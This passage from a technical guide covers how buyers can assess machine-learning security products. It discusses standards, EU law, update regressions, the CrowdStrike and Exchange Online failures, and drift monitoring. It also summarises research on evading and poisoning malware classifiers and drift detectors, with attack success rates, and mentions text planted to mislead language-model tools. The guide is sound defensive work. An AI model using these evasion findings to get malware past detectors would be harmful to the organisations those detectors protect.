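| MITRE ATLAS | Updated regularly | Attack techniques and real cases, with no test to pass |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft | Guidance on managing risk |
| UK Code of Practice | January 2025 | A duty to test, with no pass mark |
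| ETSI EN 304 223 | V2.1.1, December 2025 | A duty to test, with no pass mark |

The two catalogues are most useful for writing a contract or a test plan. For example, a buyer can use NIST's terms to specify a black-box evasion attack, and the tester will know what that means. Editions matter a little, since ETSI's list of references still cites the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy. A vendor that has "mapped its product to ATLAS" has compared its defences with a list of known attacks, which is worth doing but does not show that any defence works.

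The UK code and the ETSI standard go further by requiring developers and the organisations that deploy their systems to ensure that those systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". But neither defines how much resistance is enough, so two vendors could both claim to comply even if one loses 5% of its detections to an attack and the other loses 80%. An assessor can check that the vendor tested its product, documented its data and has a plan for incidents. These process checks have some value, because a vendor that can't say where its training data came from will struggle to remove poisoned files.

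In the UK code, "shall" marks a requirement only for organisations that choose to follow the code. ETSI's standard also creates no legal duty by itself, though a contract can make it binding. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards, which makes it the common European text but does not force vendors to use it. It is also not a harmonised standard, which would give companies a recognised way to comply with an EU law. ETSI has published a separate guide to assessing conformance, so a buyer can ask for the assessor's findings as well as the certificate.

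*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft, so no vendor can yet comply with it. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and in mid-November NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* project page, which now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI", still gave the status as "reviewing comments". One of the draft's three parts covers the use of AI in cyber defence, including sorting alerts, detecting anomalies and responding automatically. Megas and colleagues advise organisations to keep evaluating whether such tools are mature enough for their needs.

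### How the EU classes security products

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets binding security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. It requires stricter assessment for "important" products, which it divides into two classes.

| Core function of the product | Class | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Antivirus | I | The vendor, if it meets a condition explained below; otherwise an outside body |
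| Security information and event management (SIEM) | I | The same as antivirus |
| Firewall | II | Always an outside body |
| Intrusion detection or prevention | II | Always an outside body |

The European Union (2025) defines a SIEM system as one that collects data from several sources, analyses and correlates it, and presents the results for security purposes. Older guides to the product classes can be wrong, because the classes changed after the original draft. That draft, *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022), put antivirus and some firewalls in class I. The final Act keeps antivirus in class I but puts all firewalls in class II.

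A product's class depends on its core function. Including a firewall or an intrusion detector does not by itself mean a product needs a class II assessment (European Union, 2024), so an antivirus suite with a built-in firewall could stay in class I. A buyer should ask which core function the vendor declared and why.

A class I vendor can assess its own product if it fully follows a harmonised standard or an EU common specification, or holds a suitable European cybersecurity certificate, according to the guide cyberresilienceact.eu. Many of these harmonised standards are late. The Commission proposed in July to give their drafters two more months, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). Until a standard exists for its product type, an antivirus or SIEM vendor with no certificate or common specification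 to rely on will need an outside assessor.

The Act also covers the vendor's cloud processing if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. This would normally include a cloud model that antivirus software on a laptop queries for a verdict. The Act probably doesn't cover an email filter that runs entirely as an online service, with no product sold alongside it. A separate EU directive, NIS2, covers medium-sized and larger cloud service providers.

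### Duties that already apply

Most of the Act does not apply until 11 December 2027, according to the timeline on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* (CRA) pages. A vendor that advertises a "CRA-compliant" detector before then is describing its preparations. The rules for appointing outside assessors took effect in June 2026, and the Commission wants enough assessors in place by 11 December 2026.

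Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required vendors to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting in their products and severe incidents affecting the products' security. This includes products they were already selling. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, a vendor must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. These reports go to a national response team, and the Act separately requires vendors to inform affected users.

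It is less clear whether a vendor must report an evasion. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. One missed malware file would hardly count, since every detector misses some. A set of strings that gets most malware past a product, as in the Cylance case, fits the definition much better, although the researchers who found it did not consider it a software vulnerability. A buyer is safest with a contract that requires the vendor to report any reusable bypass to customers, whether or not the law does.

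The Act's technical requirements, which include safe default settings, protection from unauthorised access and security updates, concern the security of the product itself. An outside assessor might find that an intrusion detector is well built and that its vendor handles vulnerabilities properly, even though the detector misses half of all intrusions. Class II status is therefore not evidence of good detection. The Act lets buyers set stricter requirements when they choose products.

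### Why the EU AI Act mostly leaves these products out

The AI Act comes closer than the other laws and standards discussed here to requiring resistance to evasion. Article 15 applies only to high-risk AI systems, a category that includes few security products. It requires providers to declare how accurate their systems are and to take appropriate measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors.

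Under the AI Act, a system can be high-risk because it serves as a safety component, for example in critical infrastructure. Components of such infrastructure intended solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components under Recital 55, which guides interpretation of the Act but is not binding. An intrusion detector in a power station's network is therefore not high-risk merely because an undetected attack could cause a blackout.

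The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, narrows the definition of safety components to systems that could harm people's health and safety or property. One factor is whether the provider intended the system to prevent or reduce such risks. A vendor that sells one product both to stop intruders and to shut down dangerous machinery could no longer rely on the cybersecurity recital, because the product has a second purpose. A tool that monitors staff for insider threats might also be high-risk under the Act's separate rules on employment if employers use it to evaluate workers' behaviour.

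Even for high-risk systems, these duties have not started. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, and 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. The Omnibus also repeats the Cyber Resilience Act's rule that a high-risk system that meets that Act's security requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the vendor's declaration covers them. A buyer of such a system should check whether the declaration mentions evasion.

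### What a vendor may reasonably keep secret

Vendors often refuse to give details because attackers could use them, and several results in earlier sections support this concern. In the OBELISK experiments, signatures stopped far fewer attacks once the attacker knew them. Skylight followed its progress against Cylance by reading scores in a log, and the open release of Magika's parameters made it possible to attack part of Gmail. ETSI also accepts some secrecy. It requires vendors to protect any model they offer through an online interface, for example by limiting the rate of queries, and recommends checking that outputs don't let customers reverse engineer the model. Vendors also withhold details because a rival could copy a good set of features, and because training files may contain customers' data.

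Secrecy protects some things much better than others. Keeping a detector's design secret did little to stop REPLICANT. An attacker may already have anything that is on a customer's computer. Cryptographers have long assumed that an enemy knows everything about a system except the key, and Gmail's new defence follows that principle.

Most of the evidence a buyer needs would be of little use to an attacker. An attacker cannot learn how to alter malware from a false-positive rate, the number of files in a test or the date of the last bypass. A vendor can follow both ETSI's recommendation to share test findings with customers and its advice against exposing the model by reporting how often an attack worked without publishing the altered files.

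Some evidence is sensitive, such as the exact method behind a bypass that the vendor has not fixed. The vendor can show it to an independent tester under a confidentiality agreement, and the tester can give the buyer the success rate, the conditions and an opinion on the fix. The buyer has to trust the tester, so the buyer should know who chose and paid the tester, as with any product test. If the vendor refuses even this, the buyer can still buy the product, but should leave the vendor's claim of resistance out of its assurance case and plan its other defences as if the claim were false.

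## Releasing updates and monitoring the product in service

A test result applies to one version of a product, and security products change much more often than buyers test them. Microsoft releases new software and drivers for its EDR product, Defender for Endpoint, every month and can release new detection logic several times a day, according to Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment*. A product on that schedule could change more than a hundred times during a three-month trial. A vendor can also replace a model in its own cloud without installing anything on the customer's computers.

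Most of these changes are too small to justify a new trial, but some should trigger at least a partial retest.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new learned model or new features | Detection, false positives and evasion |
| A new threshold or default setting | Detection and false positives |
| A new language model, standing instructions or document search | Closed cases and planted text |
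| New permissions for an agent | Harmful actions |
| A new cloud service or log source | The whole path from event to alert |
| New business software or working habits at the customer | False positives |
| A published or suspected bypass | That attack and variants of it |
| Six months with none of these | Detection of recent malware, because of concept drift |

The buyer will miss some of these changes unless the contract requires the vendor to announce them. Running the same small test every week can catch some that the vendor doesn't announce.

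Evasion tests belong in the first row because a new model can be more accurate on ordinary files and still misclassify altered files that the old one classified correctly. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls these cases "robustness negative flips".

Language models can also fail, after an update, at tasks the previous version handled. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared older and newer versions of small open models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points in the five main comparisons. Yet on one set of programming problems, each new version failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems its predecessor had solved. No single warning sign, such as low confidence, reliably predicted the new errors, so a tester can't check only the answers the new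 model is unsure about. The failure rates may be lower for large commercial models, and none of the tasks came from security work.

*RAGFlip* (2026) examines how changing the search component that finds documents for a language model can break individual queries that used to work.

### When an update misses what the old version caught

In *Churning Out Machine Learning Models*, Krisiloff (2019), at the security company FireEye, measured how many new mistakes a malware detector makes after retraining. He trained the detector on EMBER files from January to August 2017, then added the files it had misjudged in September and October and retrained it. On files from the rest of the year, accuracy rose from 99.10% to 99.33%, but the new model made 246 mistakes that the old one had not. Adding decision trees to the old model, instead of training a new one from scratch, reduced the new mistakes to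 113 with almost the same accuracy.

Vendors with very large file collections may be unable to retrain on everything, but a detector updated only on new files is more likely to miss malware it previously caught. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) updated several Android detectors with three months of apps at a time. For one neural network, an average of 3.17% of the test malware went from caught to missed at each update, compared with 1.16% when the team also trained on all the earlier apps. For some simpler detectors, the figure exceeded 6%.

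In one study, penalising models for changing previously correct verdicts reduced one detector's lost detections from 6.44% to 1.87%. But on another dataset, the penalty also lowered a detector's overall detection rate from 85% to 81%. A vendor should therefore report lost detections and the overall detection rate together.

In this invented example, a vendor runs two versions of a detector on the same 10,000 malicious files.

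| | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version caught | 9,250 | 150 | 9,400 |
| Old version missed | 350 | 250 | 600 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

An update raises detection from 94% to 96% but misses 150 files that the old version caught. Another update that missed 20 previously caught files and caught 220 previously missed ones would have the same detection rate and be much safer for existing customers.

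Whether to release the update depends on what the 150 files are. If 120 of them belong to a ransomware family that criminals are still using, the vendor should hold the update back. Adding signatures for the 150 files would block exact copies immediately but might not stop new variants.

Harmless files need the same comparison. Two versions may each wrongly flag three of 300,000, but if they flag different programs, customers will have no exceptions for the new version's mistakes. Krisiloff also warns that other rules may depend on a model's scores. For example, a product might raise an alert when a web address is on a list of suspects and the model gives it a score above 0.5. If retraining raises all the scores, that rule will produce more alerts even if the model ranks addresses as well as before.

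### Releasing an update in stages

A cautious release has six steps:

1. Run the old and new versions on fixed sets of malicious files, harmless files and altered malware. Review the changed verdicts.
2. Run the new version silently beside the old one on live traffic. Record its verdicts but don't act on them.
3. Install it on a small group of computers.
4. Stop automatically if it crosses limits set before the release.
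5. Extend it to larger groups, with a pause after each.
6. Keep the old version ready, and check that it can be restored on a computer that won't start.

If the versions disagree on 200 of 10 million files during the silent run, analysts can examine every one.

Microsoft installs Defender updates on its own employees' devices first. According to its rollout guide, it then releases them to customers in stages, and the final stage grows from 10% to 100% of the remaining devices. It advises customers to put less valuable machines in the early groups. Those groups should still include machines that run the customer's unusual software, or they won't reveal problems with it.

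When an update goes first to a small group of computers, rare faults may not appear. If an update crashes one computer in 1,000, a group of 1,000 has a 63% chance of at least one crash, and a group of 3,000 has a 95% chance. Useful conditions for stopping the rollout include any computer failing to restart, a jump in blocked programs that the old version allowed, and computers that stop reporting.

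Releasing an update to a small group first usually reveals crashes within minutes and false blocks within days, but it seldom reveals missed malware. A smooth rollout is therefore poor evidence of good detection.

Staging also delays protection for the last group to receive an update. Microsoft says its daily detection updates are too frequent for the monthly process, so it stages them more quickly and keeps them out of the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a mistake can crash the whole computer.

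### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its Falcon product. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total.

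The file contained matching rules that engineers had written to detect the misuse of named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) states that such rules are separate from the product's AI models, so the cause was not a learned model's misjudgement.

The template for these rules defined 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. One of two new rules required a comparison with the 21st value. The software tried to read a value beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

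| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Tests of the software before its February release | The test rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it |
| A stress test in March | The test rule matched any possible value |
| Four earlier rules in live use | None of them used the 21st field |
| The automatic content checker in July | It assumed the software would supply 21 values |

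Running the actual new rules on one ordinary Windows computer would probably have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but neither precaution applied to rule files. Customers with older versions still received the faulty file, and their computers could crash if they were running version 7.11 or later.

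Withdrawing the file did not repair computers that had already crashed. Microsoft published instructions and scripts for repairing them manually, and CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again by 29 July.

CrowdStrike added a build-time check that the number of fields matches, and another check that stops the software from reading past the end of the list. It also began testing every new rule before release, sending rules out in stages, and letting customers choose when and where to install them. It hired two outside firms to review the code.

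In October 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the Australian Cyber Security Centre said in joint guidance that configuration changes, as well as code, should go through defined and tested phases (CISA, 2024). Microsoft goes further and requires security vendors in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor them (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025).

### When Exchange Online blocked legitimate mail

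In a different kind of failure, a machine-learning model in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, began marking messages from Gmail accounts as spam on 25 April 2025. Microsoft had restored the previous model by 1 May, according to BornCity's *Exchange Online*. Earlier that week, a model had flagged legitimate emails with Adobe links for two days, apparently because they resembled spam, as TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* reports. Neither report gives the number of messages affected.

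The Gmail error lasted for days, while CrowdStrike withdrew its file in a little over an hour. One likely reason is that a crash is obvious, whereas people may not notice an email that never arrives. Monitoring the share of each large provider's mail that is blocked would make such an error easier to spot. If a filter normally blocks 2% of Gmail messages and suddenly blocks 30%, the release should stop even if the total amount of blocked mail looks normal.

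Microsoft said customers could create rules to let Gmail messages through in the meantime. Such a rule can also let through phishing from Gmail accounts, so it should have an expiry date.

Restoring the old detector may not undo what the new one did. In February 2026, Exchange Online again quarantined legitimate messages, this time as phishing. In the explanation quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing*, Microsoft blamed changing criteria for identifying suspicious emails but did not mention a learned model. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* reports that by 10 February, five days after the problem began, a fault in the unblocking process was delaying the release of messages. A rollback test should therefore include releasing quarantined messages and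 restoring blocked files.

### Monitoring before the correct answers arrive

A company may not learn for months that its product missed a malicious file, so it also needs warning signs that don't depend on knowing the correct verdict.

The number of alerts is the easiest measure to track. If a detector raises an average of 100 independent alerts a day, most days will have between about 80 and 120. A day with 30 deserves as much attention as a day with 300, because a log source may have failed. Real alerts often come in bursts, which makes the daily count vary more, so the company should base its limits for that count on its own past data.

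A model's scores can change before the number of alerts does. Suppose a product flags files that score above 0.9, and the share of files scoring between 0.5 and 0.9 rises from 1% to 4% in a week. The cause could be new malware, new business software or a model update. Someone has to examine a sample of those files to find out.

The company can also track how often analysts overrule the product. A rise suggests the product is making more mistakes. A fall may mean it has improved or that analysts have stopped checking its output.

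Reviewing a random sample of the items a product has classified as harmless works better for alerts than for files. If one in 100 alerts that a tool closes is a real attack, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one attack. Malicious files are usually too rare for this, so reviewers should choose files that scored just below the detection threshold or that appear on few computers. This finds more misses, but it doesn't give an overall miss rate.

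The company can check the product in service by planting test cases with known answers. Each day, it can run a harmless imitation of an attack on a test computer and check that an alert reaches an analyst. It should vary the imitations, because a signature may still detect a familiar one after the learned model has stopped working.

### Drift detectors and uncertain cases

A drift detector looks for files that differ from those in the model's training data. Transcend, a method from 2017, is designed to identify an ageing model before its performance starts to fall. A later version, Transcendent, calculates how typical a file is of each class. Suppose the model classifies a file as harmless. If 40% of the harmless training files are at least as unusual for their class as this file is, the prediction's credibility is 0.40. If 5% of the malware training files are at least as unusual for malware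 as this file is, its confidence is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Multiplying the two gives 0.38. A file with figures of 2% and 1% would score 0.02 × 0.99, or about 0.02, making it a much better candidate for review.

Another method, CADE, uses a neural network to convert each file into a short list of numbers, so that similar files are close together. It measures the file's distance *d* from the centre of each class and compares it with the median distance *m* for that class's training files:

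anomaly score = |*d* − *m*| / (*b* × *m*)

Here *b* is a constant. CADE uses the lower of the file's two scores, so a file counts as unusual only if it fits neither class well.

The product can withhold a verdict on the most unusual files and send them to a sandbox or an analyst, which is called rejection. Rejection helps only if the malware looks unusual, and an attacker can try to make it look like an ordinary harmless file.

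Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested attacks on both methods in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. The attacker knew 10% of the training files, built substitute models and looked for one set of changes that would work on any malware. To succeed, an altered file had to get past the classifier and stay out of the 500 most unusual files, which analysts would inspect. The table shows how often the attack met the first condition, using a substitute of the same design as the classifier.

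| Files | Changes allowed | Success against the classifier alone |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 17 features, each by up to 25% of its range | 77.7% |
| Windows | 17 features, each by up to 50% of its range | 97.6% |
| Windows | 17 features, each by up to 100% of its range | 100% |
| Android | 50 features | 72.1% |
| Android | 500 features | 98.9% |

The largest changes to malware got more of it past the classifier, but they were less useful against CADE. They made the files look unlike anything in the training data, so attacks that had to evade both the classifier and CADE could succeed less often. Transcendent helped less against large changes because it measures how far a file is from the boundary between harmless and malicious. Malware pushed far onto the harmless side could therefore look like a typical harmless file. On Windows files, Transcendent was much easier to evade when it used the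 classifier's own internal representation than when it used a separate network like CADE's.

Poisoning the training data with 1,000 harmless files that contained a trigger raised the success rate of the smallest Windows change against the classifier alone from 77.7% to 85.5%. But adding more poison sometimes made the combined attack less successful, because the drift detector's network learned to place files with the trigger further from ordinary harmless ones.

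The study assumes that analysts can review 500 files, about 8% of the month's Windows files and 12% of its Android files, which is a far larger share than analysts at a large company could inspect. The attacker also designed each change to mislead a substitute for either the classifier or the drift detector's network, so an attack designed against both might do better. However, the team changed feature values and did not build working malware. A buyer should test the classifier and drift detector together, with changes of several sizes, because the best attack on the classifier may not be the best attack on the pair.

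### After a suspected bypass

When malware appears to have got past a product, the security team should first check that the product was running, up to date and allowed to scan that location. It can then take these steps:

1. Preserve the original file or message in isolated storage, along with its hash, the time, the product version, the settings and every layer's verdict. Avoid uploading it to a public service, which could expose private data or alert the attacker.
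2. Protect the company with another layer. Block the file's hash and the sender, isolate affected computers, and search the logs for other copies.
3. Notify the vendor through a secure channel. Ask for a temporary defence and a date for the fix. The vendor may also have legal reporting duties.
4. Retest the original after the fix, then a trivially changed copy, then other malware altered in the same way. Include harmless files with the same feature, such as the same packer.
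5. Remove temporary rules that are no longer needed, and add the new test cases to the regression set.

If the repaired product catches the original file but only two of 20 variants, the vendor has probably blocked that file without fixing the weakness. The company should keep its temporary protection until the product catches the variants too.

### Which actions can be automatic

Waiting for approval gives an attack more time, while acting automatically risks disrupting legitimate work. The cost rule for flagging an item applies here too. If *p* is the probability that the activity is malicious, *L* the extra damage from waiting for a person and *C* the cost of acting wrongly, the product should act automatically when

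*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose that isolating a laptop by mistake costs £200 and waiting during a real attack costs £20,000. The product should isolate the laptop if the probability of a real attack is above about 1%. If both mistakes cost £200,000 for a hospital server, the probability must be above 50%. These figures are invented, but even rough cost estimates separate the easy cases from the difficult ones.

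| Action | Cost of an error | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine an attachment | A message arrives late | The product |
| Isolate an ordinary laptop | One employee can't work | The product, above a set threshold |
| Isolate a critical server | Many people lose a service | A person on duty |
| Delete a file permanently | The company may lose data | A person, with the file in quarantine meanwhile |
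| Pause an update | Some computers get new protection later | The release system |
| Roll back an update on all computers | Protection may weaken everywhere | A person, after a test on a few computers |
| Create a permanent exception | Attackers may be able to use it | Two people |

The formula treats each error separately, but a faulty update can cause the same error on thousands of computers at once. A company can limit the damage by requiring approval once the product has isolated, say, 20 computers in an hour. The product could also reach that limit while responding to fast-moving ransomware, so it should immediately alert someone with the authority to raise it.
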